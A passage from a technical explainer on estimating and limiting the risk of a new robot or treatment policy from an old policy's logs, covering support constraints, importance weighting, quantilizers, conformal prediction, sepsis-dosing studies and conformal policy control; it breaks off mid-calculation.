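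Applying the earlier clean-year calculation to 20 clean trials of B gives an upper limit of about 14% on its harm rate at 95% confidence. For the old policy, with 1,000 clean encounters, the limit is 0.3%. Over the next 1,000 encounters, the upper limit on expected accidents is about 3 for the old policy and 140 for the new one. Matching the old policy's limit would take 1,000 clean trials of B, which the old policy would need 50,000 encounters to produce.

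A distribution constraint limits the exposure. If it allows B in at most 4% of encounters, B can cause harm in at most 4% × 14%, or about 0.6%, of encounters.

The threshold in a support constraint doesn't solve the problem, because it applies to how frequently an action was tried, while the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. A 1% threshold permits B whether the log contains 1,000 encounters or one million. In the larger log, 2% of encounters is 20,000 trials, and if all were clean, the bound would be 0.015%.

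One clean trial would be enough if B always had the same outcome in the same state. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a log gives a policy's exact value, whatever the reward, only if the outcome frequencies in the log match the true probabilities wherever the policy goes. A single example is enough for a match when outcomes are fixed, but it may take infinitely many when they are random. In the office, the outcome might depend on whether someone steps out of a doorway, so the 14% still applies.

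### What happens after fifty in a row

Suppose that each skipped reading adds 1 centimeter to the robot's position error, and each reading resets the error to zero. The old policy skipped one reading in 50, at random, so two skips in a row would occur less than once in 1,000 encounters. The new policy skips every reading. After 30 markers it is 30 centimeters off, enough to put it on the top step of the stairwell. If the old policy never skipped twice in a row, all 20 clean trials took place with an error of about 1 centimeter, so even the 14% bound does not apply to the thirtieth skip in a row.

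A support constraint checks each action against the current state. If the log records the position error, it contains no state with an error of 30 centimeters, so there are no logged actions to compare with. If the log does not record the error, every marker looks the same and the constraint permits B each time.

The problem appears in Kumar and colleagues' theory as a term f(ε), the smallest share of time that the old policy spent in any state the new policy could reach by taking only supported actions. Their bound is

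C(new) ≤ C(old) × [1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) f(ε))]

where C measures how far a policy's states can stray from the logged ones, and multiplies the errors in the learned values. For the old policy, the probability of fifty skips in a row is 0.02^50, or about 10⁻⁸⁵. Dividing by a number that small leaves a bound with no practical content. Kumar and colleagues left it to later work to design algorithms that constrain the states directly.

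Safe sequences can also disappear when an algorithm learns step by step. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, prove this for a corridor in which the robot chooses a safe or a risky action at each step. Suppose 20% of logged trips come from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest come from a policy that acts safely at 70% of steps. A policy that copies the average behavior takes the safe action 76% of the time. Over 50 steps, only about one of its trips in a million is free of risky actions, compared with at least 20% of the logged trips. Giving more weight to safe actions helps, but the weight has to grow with the length of the trip. For 95% of 50-step trips to be entirely safe, safe actions need about 300 times the weight of risky ones. Copying only the trips that were safe from start to finish solves the problem for trips of any length.

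### Safe behavior from the wrong reward

Some offline algorithms take later states into account through *pessimism*, which gives a low value to any action that could lead out of the data, even many steps later. Surprisingly, this can also help policies perform well when they are trained on wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents in all. In the task where a one-legged robot should hop forward quickly without falling, policies trained on wrong rewards often outperformed the policy that had collected the data. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

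Li and colleagues trace the effect to how the data were collected. A recording stops when the robot falls, so long recordings show robots that stayed upright. A pessimistic algorithm avoids situations the data don't cover, and it can only do that by imitating the long recordings. In effect, it maximizes whatever reward it is given while staying within the data's support for the whole trajectory. The researchers call this a "survival instinct".

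One of their results applies to an accident-free log. If the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data produces a policy that visits only safe states with high probability. This holds even if the reward is wrong. Such an algorithm would keep the office robot at 1 m/s and, if the log records the position error, stop it from skipping fifty readings.

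The useful behavior disappears under several conditions. Datasets collected from many different policies offer both good and bad ways to stay within the data, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained with the true ones. In the half-cheetah task, every recording has the same length, so length carries no information, and in most cases agents trained with wrong rewards at best roughly matched the old policy. Weak pessimism can also cause failure: CQL, a popular algorithm without the pessimism guarantee that Li and colleagues prove for others, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the two-legged walker. Finally, if the data is biased in a harmful direction, even the correct reward may not lead to the right behavior.

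More varied data gave the robot hand better behavior to select from, but variety also makes an offline policy depend more on having the right reward. If an owner collects more varied data that include unsafe states, the policy can stay within the data and still be unsafe.

### Violations on the benchmark

*Offline safe reinforcement learning* adds an explicit limit on cost. The standard test is DSRL, a set of 38 simulated tasks introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Its logs record the cost at each step of more than 75,000 trajectories, many of which exceed the limit. The table shows average cost divided by the limit for selected tasks from the three simulators, so a policy passes at 1 or below.

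| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all trajectories | 2.30 | 3.35 | 2.09 |
| Copy only trajectories within the limit | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| BCQ with a cost penalty | 2.88 | 3.70 | 1.01 |
| BEAR with a cost penalty | 2.06 | 2.91 | 0.30 |

BCQ and BEAR stay near logged actions, but these logs contain violations, so the algorithm has to rely on its cost estimates to avoid unsafe actions. Liu and colleagues identify errors in these estimates as the main weakness of such methods. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, BEAR had low cost but earned almost no reward. Copying only the safe trajectories did better on the first two sets of tasks, though it lost some reward.

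Li and colleagues also tried their idea on tasks of this kind by deleting every step with a cost and running ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialized algorithm for each task, except on tasks that involve driving in circles, where costs remained high.

Recent methods pass more often. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports policies within the limit on all 38 tasks. *DexDICE* (2026) describes a method that imitates ten safe and ten high-reward trajectories, along with the full unlabeled log. The method passes on 31 of 38 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark. In these tests, a support constraint worked better than matching the distribution of the safe examples, which made the policy copy the examples' inefficiencies.

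Passing the test is a weak standard, however. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets limits of 10, 20 and 40 units of cost per episode for some tasks and 20, 40 and 80 for others. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes that the test uses average cost per episode, so a policy can pass while violating the constraint in individual states. That paper uses three training runs with 20 episodes each. Even if all 60 episodes stayed within the limit, the true share of episodes above it could be as high as 5%.

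Haroon and Fleming measured how often individual episodes exceed the limit. Their method uses comparisons between short clips to score whole trajectories for safety, then copies the best-scoring ones. The method passed on 12 of 15 tasks, and so did copying only the trajectories known to be safe. Three established methods that used a cost label for every step passed on five, four and two. But when Haroon and Fleming ran the policies and pooled the episodes from all 15 tasks, the bound on the chance that an episode exceeds the limit was 22.4% for their method, 24.3% for copying only safe trajectories and 62.7% for copying all trajectories.

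On the swimmer task, a policy trained to copy only safe trajectories averaged a cost of about 37 against a limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming attribute such failures partly to copying errors and partly to trajectories that were only just within the limit. Their own method can certify, from 200 labeled trajectories, that at most a quarter of the selected training data is unsafe. It did so on four of the 15 tasks. On the swimmer task, well under a quarter of the selected data was unsafe, but the resulting policy still averaged a cost of 59. They conclude that a clean training set does not guarantee a safe policy.

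All these algorithms had some information about what counts as unsafe. The office log has no violations and no nonzero cost labels. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies this situation and adds a description of the constraint to the safe data, since the data alone don't define it. The owner could write such a description, but would still need to know how often the trained policy violates the constraint. Haroon and Fleming could find out by running their policies in a simulator, where collisions do no harm.

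## Estimating the new policy's risk from the old policy's data

An owner without a trustworthy simulator can sometimes estimate the candidate policy's risk from the old policy's log, without running the candidate. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. It works if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the candidate would take often, and it becomes less reliable the more rarely the old policy took them.

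### Reweighting old outcomes

Suppose the office corridor has a blind corner. The old policy stops to look on 95% of its passes and drives straight through on the other 5%, chosen at random. The robot has never hit anyone, but the log records a loss of 1 whenever a person had to jump aside. This happens on 10% of the passes where the robot drives through and on 0.5% of those where it stops. The old policy's risk is therefore

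0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.975%

or about 0.98%. The candidate policy would drive through half the time, so its risk is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 5.25%

The owner doesn't know the rates of 10% and 0.5% and has only the logged passes. Prinster and colleagues state the identity that connects the log to the candidate. In a situation x, the candidate's expected loss is the sum, over all actions, of the action's probability times its loss. Multiplying and dividing each term by the old policy's probability changes nothing:

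Σ π_new(a | x) ℓ(x, a) = Σ π_old(a | x) × [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] × ℓ(x, a)

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's actions, and the log is a sample of those. The owner can therefore multiply each logged loss by its likelihood ratio w and take the average:

estimated risk = (w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ) / n

Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. Each pass where the robot drove through gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each pass where it stopped gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. In 1,000 logged passes, the owner can expect 50 drive-throughs with 5 losses and 950 stops with 4.75 losses. The new policy's estimated risk is (10 × 5 + 0.53 × 4.75)/1,000, or 5.25%. The owner can calculate this without modeling the corner or the people behind it.

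The estimate depends almost entirely on those five losses. One more or one fewer would change it by a full percentage point. A common measure of this fragility is the *effective sample size*:

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are the same and shrinks as a few weights dominate. Here it is 190, so by this formula 1,000 passes by the old policy are about as informative as 190 passes by the candidate. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe the formula as a popular heuristic. In this case 190 is too high, because the harm occurs mostly on the passes with large weights. The risk estimate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, about what the owner would get from 100 passes by the candidate.

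The table shows what happens if the old policy was more cautious. The candidate's true risk is 5.25% in every row.

| Old policy drives through on | Such passes in 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of passes | 50 | 10 | 190 | 2.2 points |
| 0.5% of passes | 5 | 100 | 20 | 7.1 points |
| no passes | 0 | undefined | none | undefined |

In the second row, there is about a 60% chance that none of the drive-throughs ended in harm. The estimate is then about 0.25%, a twentieth of the true risk. If one did end in harm, the estimate is about 10%.

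The last row is the most dangerous because software can still produce a number for it. A program that uses only the logged actions gives every pass a weight of 0.5 and estimates the risk at 0.25%. It also reports an effective sample size of 1,000, since all the weights are equal. The owner can catch this error by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here.

### Limiting the largest ratio

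If a log contains no losses at all, the reweighted estimate is zero for every candidate, however reckless. The owner can still calculate an upper limit. If no likelihood ratio exceeds W, and losses are never negative, then replacing every ratio by W can only increase the sum:

candidate's risk ≤ W × old policy's risk

At the blind corner, W is 10 and the limit is 9.75%, while the true risk is 5.25%. The limit would be exact if all of the old policy's harm came from driving through. For a clean log, the owner can use the 3/n bound for the old policy's risk. For the wall markers described earlier, this gives a limit of 50 × 0.3% = 15%, close to the 14% from counting the 20 clean trials directly.

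Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent around this limit and called it a *quantilizer*. It starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would probably take. It ranks them by expected reward, keeps the top share q, and picks one of those at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal definition and proves the property that matters for safety:

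quantilizer's probability of action a ≤ (reference probability of a) / q

The largest ratio is therefore 1/q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The office robot's owner could have the old policy plan 100 trips, discard the 90 with the lowest predicted reward and run one of the remaining 10 at random. If the old policy collides on at most 0.03% of trips, the robot will then collide on at most 0.3%. The owner doesn't need to define a collision or detect one in the plans for this bound to hold.

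Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee under these conditions. A strategy that ever takes an action outside the reference distribution's support has no guarantee, because the hidden loss of that action could be arbitrarily large. Carey points out that some methods combining imitation with reward maximization have this defect.

The condition that losses are never negative matters because the hidden benefits of some actions can otherwise cancel the hidden harm of others, making the old policy's average look fine. A quantilizer might then select only the harmful actions. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, quantilizers have no guarantee, and imitating the demonstrations is the only strategy that does.

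Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a misleading reward. On all three tasks, they outperformed agents that simply maximized the reward. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The theorem also assumes exact access to the reference distribution, whereas the experiments had to approximate it from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded attempts.

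### Ratios multiply over a trip

A trip involves many decisions, and each one affects which states the robot reaches next. The probability of a whole trip is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of how the environment responds. When the owner divides the candidate's probability of a trip by the old policy's, the environment's part cancels out, provided that the environment has stayed the same. The weight of a trip is then

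w(trip) = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

This product accounts for the new states without a model of how the robot moves, but it can become very large. A ratio of only 1.2 at each of 50 steps multiplies to about 9,100. With a clean-year bound of 0.03%, a product that large would put the limit on the candidate's risk above 100%. To keep the product at or below 10 over 50 steps, the owner would have to keep every ratio below about 1.047.

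The effective sample size falls just as quickly. If each trip passes four blind corners like the one above, 1,000 trips by the old policy provide about as much information as one trip by the candidate.

Quantilizers have the same problem, and MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes a new choice at each of 50 steps, its cost is bounded only by 10⁵⁰ times the reference cost. The robot avoids this if it ranks whole trips and chooses once, as in the example above. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

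Statisticians have several ways to make the estimates less erratic. They can weight a loss only by the decisions made before it, since later ones can't have caused it. They can divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimate in a plausible range but biases it in small samples. *Doubly robust* methods start from a model's predictions and use the log only to correct them:

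estimate = model's prediction for the candidate + average of w × (actual loss − predicted loss)

When the model is accurate, the corrections are small, so large weights distort the estimate less. The corrections also remove a poor model's error on average, provided the weights are right. None of these methods provides information about actions that the old policy never took.

### Bounds from past errors

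The owner can't tell from an average how badly a single trip might go. A policy that always stays 40 centimeters from people has the same average distance as one that alternates equally between 5 and 75. Conformal prediction, mentioned earlier as a way to set filter thresholds, produces a range for the next outcome.

Suppose the owner has a formula that predicts the robot's stopping distance, along with 99 measured stops that weren't used to develop it. For each stop, the owner calculates the *error*, which is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual distances. The owner then picks the 90th smallest error, say 4 centimeters. If the formula predicts 50 centimeters for the next stop, the range is 46 to 54 centimeters.

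The range will contain the next stopping distance with a probability of at least 90%. The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 99 old stops and the new one is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The proof holds even if the formula is bad, but a bad formula makes the errors large and the range wide. In general, if there are n old stops and the owner accepts a share α of misses, the range uses the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

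A 90% range does little to predict a rare accident. If the candidate harms someone on 5.25% of passes, the prediction "no harm" is right on 94.75% of them, so it meets a 90% standard. The owner has to either predict something that varies on every pass, such as the distance to the nearest person, or set α much lower. With α = 0.0003, the rule needs at least 3,333 old cases to give a finite range.

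### Weighting the errors

Exchangeability fails as soon as the new cases come from a different mix than the old ones. Tibshirani and colleagues repaired the method for covariate shift, where the inputs change but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. Each old error gets a weight that depends on how much more common its input has become. If w(x) is the new probability of input x divided by the old one, the weights for predicting a new case with input x are

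pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)]

p_new = w(x) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)]

The threshold is the smallest error v for which the old errors no larger than v have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The new case's error is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If the new case's weight, p_new, exceeds α, the weights of the old errors total less than 1 − α, so the threshold and the range are both infinite.

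For instance, suppose the robot carried heavy parcels on 10 of 100 measured stops, and next month half its parcels will be heavy. Each old stop with a heavy parcel gets w = 5, and p_new for the next heavy parcel is 5/105, or about 5%. Because this is below 10%, the 90% range is finite. If only one of the 100 stops had a heavy parcel, its w would be 50 and p_new would be 33%. The method would then give an infinite range, which is correct because the owner has only one relevant measurement. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the method with a similar change in the frequencies of two groups.

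Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They deliberately changed the mix of test cases and aimed for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal ranges contained the true value in only 82.2% of cases, compared with 90.8% for weighted ranges. The weighted method's coverage varied more across the 5,000 repetitions, entirely because its effective sample size was smaller.

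A change of policy fits this scheme if the input includes the action, because the ratio is then the familiar likelihood ratio. But the owner may want a range before knowing which action the candidate will pick. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, solve this for single decisions. They weight each old case by how much more likely its outcome y has become in situation x:

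w(x, y) = P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)

The method trains one model to predict the outcomes of each action and another to imitate the old policy. It averages the predicted outcomes over each policy's actions and divides one average by the other to get the estimate. It then tests 100 possible values of y and keeps those whose error lies within the weighted threshold.

The table shows their results on simulated data for the largest change of policy, with a target of 90%.

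| Method | Coverage | Average length of range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 85% | 9.0 |
| Outcome model alone | 87% | 8.3 |
| Importance weighting, same range for every situation | 94% | 43.1 |
| Conformal off-policy prediction | 91% | 10.0 |

The outcome model does worse when used alone than when used to compute weights for the conformal method, which supports the researchers' hypothesis that the conformal method is less sensitive to the model's errors. Ordinary conformal prediction, which ignores the change of policy, doesn't always produce ranges that are too narrow. On a dataset of website recommendations, its coverage rose from 91% to 96% as the policies diverged.

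These guarantees hold on average across situations, so a 90% range could hold on every pass through the open corridor and fail on most passes near the stairs. The guarantees are also averages over the logs that the owner might have collected, although the owner has only one. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) addresses the second problem with ranges whose coverage holds, with high probability, for the log the owner has.

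A recent extension, *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026), offers a different guarantee by limiting the probability of treating a person who would have done better without treatment. In the paper's example, an intervention benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, so a policy that maximizes the average outcome would treat everyone. The probability of such harm is hard to measure because nobody observes the same person both with and without treatment, so the method relies on observable stand-ins. If the data come from a randomized experiment, the limit holds exactly for any sample size. The researchers applied the method to an experiment with AI interventions meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

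### What breaks the guarantee

The proofs assume that the old policy covered what the new one does. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) requires full support, which the office log lacks above 1 m/s. Taufiq and colleagues' theorem only requires overlap in the outcomes, so it would apply if driving at 3 m/s led to distances from people that also occurred at 1 m/s. But to calculate the weights, the owner would need to know how often each distance occurs at 3 m/s, and the log contains no such data.

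Estimated weights can also hide missing overlap. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated theirs by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. In about 2% of cases, one type of classifier gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which made the weight infinite and caused numerical problems. They therefore kept the classifier's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could exceed 99. The cap did no harm in their test, where coverage was 91.0%. In the office, the same cap would make an action that nobody has tried look merely rare.

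Errors in the weights reduce coverage even where the policies overlap. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ × (average absolute error of the weights)

If the weights, which average 1, are off by 0.2 on average, a 90% guarantee becomes an 80% guarantee. The owner can't calculate this loss without knowing the true weights. If the treatment probabilities also have to be estimated, Jin and Egami's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the model of either the treatment probabilities or the outcomes converges to the truth. An owner whose robot chooses at random can avoid this problem by logging the exact probability of each action.

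Hidden causes are a worse problem, because no statistic from the log can detect them. Suppose a person steered the robot by remote control and drove through the blind corner only when they heard no footsteps. The log has no sound, and its drive-throughs look harmless because the operator avoided the dangerous ones. A candidate without a microphone would drive through whether or not someone was coming, so the reweighted estimate of its risk would be far too low. More data of the same kind would make the owner more confident in the wrong estimate. Statisticians call such a cause a *confounder*.

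Finally, the same action in the same situation must still lead to the same distribution of outcomes. This condition fails if the brake pads wear down, or if people walk differently because the robot is faster. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) allows for some change of this kind. It combines reweighted old cases with fully weighted cases from the new conditions, so the owner needs some new cases before using it.

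Another approach is to calculate how badly the new policy could perform if the environment has changed by a limited amount. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lets the probabilities of what happens next differ from the logged ones by up to a factor Λ. The researchers tested this in a simulator of hospital patients, using data from a well-trained policy to evaluate a barely trained one as a risky candidate. One estimator gave the candidate a worst-case value of 0.532 with no change allowed, 0.515 with Λ = 2 and 0.338 with Λ = 4. The owner has to choose Λ from knowledge of the environment.

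### Sepsis treatment

These problems are well documented in intensive care. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers have trained policies on hospital records to choose the doses. Trying such a policy on patients without evidence would be unethical, so its developers must first evaluate it on the records of what doctors did.

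Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined how well this works. They used the records of 19,275 patients, divided into four-hour intervals. Each of two treatments had five dose levels, giving 25 possible actions per interval. A policy scored up to +100 for a patient who survived and down to −100 for one who died. The learned policy recommended exactly one action in each interval, so a patient's weight was zero unless the doctors had chosen the recommended action in every interval.

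The test set contained 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 of them had a weight above zero under the learned policy. The formula given earlier could only yield a lower number, because it also accounts for differences among those weights. Even a policy that always recommended the doctors' most common action matched just 167 patients. Patients who matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the doctors' actions to differ from the policy's.

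One standard estimator rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all others, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched that policy, and doctors mostly withhold treatment from patients who are less ill. Estimates from a model of the disease were less erratic but far too optimistic. They put the learned policy's value at about 70, but even a policy that saved every patient would score only about 50 with stays of the usual length.

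Some researchers had used the simpler check of whether patients survived more often when the doctors' dose was close to the recommended one. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for the learned policy, but also for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients whose doses differed most from the recommendation were mainly the sickest.

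They advise staying close to what doctors already do, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." They also recommend checking the distribution of the weights and evaluating policies that give several actions a positive probability, so that more patients count toward the estimate.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) omits off-policy evaluation, partly because a policy of never treating critical patients could still score very well. The paper notes that doctors treat such patients unless the family decides to end extraordinary measures. That decision affects both the treatment and the outcome, so it is a confounder if the records omit it.

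Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, kept importance weighting but adjusted both the policy and the weights. They evaluated a policy that follows the learned recommendation 90% of the time and an estimate of the doctors' behavior the other 10%, which prevents most weights from being zero. They also capped the weight of a sequence of H steps at 1.438^H, which is still about 1,400 for the 20 steps of an 80-hour record. Shorter time steps gave better policies overall but made evaluation harder, because each patient's weight is a product of more ratios. Sun and Tang also had to estimate the doctors' probabilities. Estimates from a neural network gave a low effective sample size, so they reported only the results from another method.

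*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) limits the ratio by design. A language model trained to imitate doctors assigns a probability to each of the 25 actions. The system draws N candidate actions from this distribution, and a second model picks the one with the best predicted outcome, favoring predictions on which its two parts agree. An action can only be picked if it is among the N draws, so its probability is at most N times what the language model gave it. This works much like a quantilizer and has the same weakness over long sequences, because the limit multiplies at each step. Even with N = 2, it reaches 2¹³, or 8,192, over an average stay of 13 intervals. The language model may also give probability to actions that doctors rarely or never took in similar cases, and Pei and colleagues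 acknowledge that their design does not guarantee that the records cover the actions it picks.

A doubly robust estimate put the new policy's value 0.214 above the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. A second method, *fitted Q evaluation*, also favored the new policy. It avoids likelihood ratios by training a network to predict the policy's long-term results, but it must extrapolate wherever the records lack the recommended treatment. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* relies on this method to evaluate a policy that doses steroids. It estimates the policy's value at 1.94 and the doctors' at 1.84 in one hospital database, and at 1.82 and 1.71 in another, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. An unrecorded cause of the doctors' choices could shift a whole interval without widening it. Agreement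 between methods or databases does not rule this out, because doctors everywhere treat sicker patients differently and may see signs of illness that no database contains.

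## Choosing how far the new policy may depart from the old one

At the blind corner in the office, the old policy's risk is about 1% and the candidate's is 5.25%. An owner whose risk tolerance α is 2% can't run the candidate as it is. The robot could still drive straight through on a share of passes between the old policy's 5% and the candidate's 50%. The owner has to find the right share without trying any that are too high.

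### Why the winning estimate is too low

If we estimate the risk of many policies from the log and run the boldest one that appears to stay within 2%, we tend to pick a policy whose risk was underestimated. Prinster and colleagues explain why this happens even when each estimate is correct on average. Chance makes some estimates too high and others too low, and a policy is more likely to pass if its estimate is too low. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*.

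Suppose the owner has trained ten candidates, each with a true risk of 3%, and each estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. Each candidate has a 16% chance of an estimated risk of 2% or less. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten has such an estimate is 82%, in which case the owner runs a policy with a true risk of 3%. Estimates from a single log share some of their errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

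The owner could set aside half of the log and use it only to check the chosen policy. But 1,000 passes contain only about five harmful drive-throughs, so each half would have two or three. And if the owner rejects the first policy and tests another on the same half, they are using that half to choose a policy as well as check it.

With many algorithms, the user limits the departure directly by setting a penalty on divergence (common in language-model training), a cap on the likelihood ratio, or the size of a region around the old behavior. Prinster and colleagues object that none of these numbers corresponds to a failure rate. Users have to find by trial and error which setting keeps failures below 2%, and some of the settings they try will be too risky.

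### Data that depend on earlier data

Weighted conformal prediction, described in the previous section, assumes that the new inputs are independent of the old cases. This assumption fails if a model trained on the old cases picks the new inputs. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this *feedback covariate shift*. Its main example is a protein engineer who measures the brightness of some fluorescent proteins, trains a model on the measurements and uses it to propose a brighter protein. The relation between a protein's sequence and its brightness stays the same, but the proposal depends on the measurements.

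The method changes the weights. It treats each measured protein in turn as the new one and all the others as the training data. It calculates how likely a model trained on those others would be to propose the protein, then divides by the protein's probability in the original data. With these weights, the range contains the true brightness with a probability of at least 1 − α, whatever the model. The proof requires that the original data could have included any protein the model might propose.

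The method requires a lot of computation because the new protein's brightness is unknown, so it has to try many possible values. In one experiment, with 96 training proteins and 111 possible values, a naive version would train 10,767 models. For simple linear models, Fannjiang and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only 97. They tested the method on a dataset with measurements of all 8,192 combinations of two parent proteins that differ at 13 positions, so they could look up the brightness of any design.

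In practice, designers work in rounds, and each round's data depend on all the earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the guarantee to this case. They ask how probable it is that case i came last, given the full set of cases but not their order:

weight of case i = (total probability of all orderings that end with case i) / (total probability of all orderings)

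This works for any process that has a probability density, but considering every ordering is impractical, since 20 old cases and one new case already have about 5 × 10¹⁹. A practical version considers only the last few rounds. In a test on ten rounds of protein design with a neural network, versions that accounted for the last three or four rounds kept coverage at the target throughout, while methods that ignored earlier rounds fell below it.

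Some of the ranges were infinitely wide, which Prinster and colleagues took as a sign that the design procedure was too aggressive. When they limited how strongly the model could favor any one design, the ranges became finite and coverage held. They describe this as a dilemma, because control involves change but statistics requires consistency.

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using their ranges to decide how aggressive a design procedure should be. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues point out that this invalidates the guarantee. The ranges are valid for a policy fixed in advance, but choosing a policy based on its ranges makes the policy depend on the data in a way the weights do not account for.

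### From conformal risk control to policies

Prinster and colleagues presented a method that includes the choice of policy in the guarantee at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It builds on *conformal risk control*, a technique for choosing a setting λ that makes a system more or less cautious. For example, a program that labels images misses fewer correct labels if it lists more of them. Conformal risk control picks the boldest setting for which

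[ℓ₁(λ) + … + ℓₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

where ℓᵢ(λ) is the loss in old case i under setting λ, and B is the largest possible loss. Including B treats the next case as if it will go as badly as possible. The expected loss in the next case is then at most α, provided that the cases are exchangeable and a more cautious setting never increases the loss.

That last condition can fail for policies. Suppose the candidate is better than the old policy at leaving room for people but worse at checking corners. A small step toward the candidate might then lower the risk, while a larger step might raise it. If the owner tests the boldest settings first, they could stop at one that passes by luck while more cautious settings fail.

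Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the cautious end and stop at the first failure. They also prove that this precaution isn't sufficient. In their counterexample with three cases, whichever case comes last, the other two lead the procedure to the setting where the last one has its maximum loss, 1.5 times α. A guarantee also requires the chosen setting to be stable, meaning that it changes little when one old case is replaced by another.

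### Clipping the candidate

Conformal policy control creates a range of policies between the old one and the candidate by limiting the likelihood ratio to a number β:

π_β(a | x) = min[π_new(a | x), β × π_old(a | x)] / ψ(β)

The minimum clips each action's probability to at most β times its probability under the old policy. Dividing by ψ(β), the sum of the probabilities after clipping, makes them add up to 1 again. At the blind corner, the candidate drives through ten times as often as the old policy, so β = 10 clips nothing and the result is the candidate. At β = 0.5, clipping reduces both actions to half their old probabilities, so dividing by ψ(β) gives the old policy.

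The algorithm starts with the smallest β and moves up through a list of values. For each one it reweights the logged losses, as in the previous section, and adds a worst-case term for the next case:

estimated risk = (w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ + w_max B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max)

Each wᵢ is the clipped policy's likelihood ratio for the logged action, and w_max is the largest weight the next case could have. The algorithm stops when the estimated risk exceeds α and keeps the last β for which it did not.

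With α = 2% and no worst-case term, the owner would choose a β of about 1.9, and the robot would drive through on 16% of passes. With 1,000 logged passes and a maximum loss of 1, the worst-case term reduces β to about 1.5 and the share to 13%. Each logged drive-through then has a weight of 2.6, and each stop has a weight of 0.91. With the expected five losses from drive-throughs and 4.75 from stops, the estimated risk is

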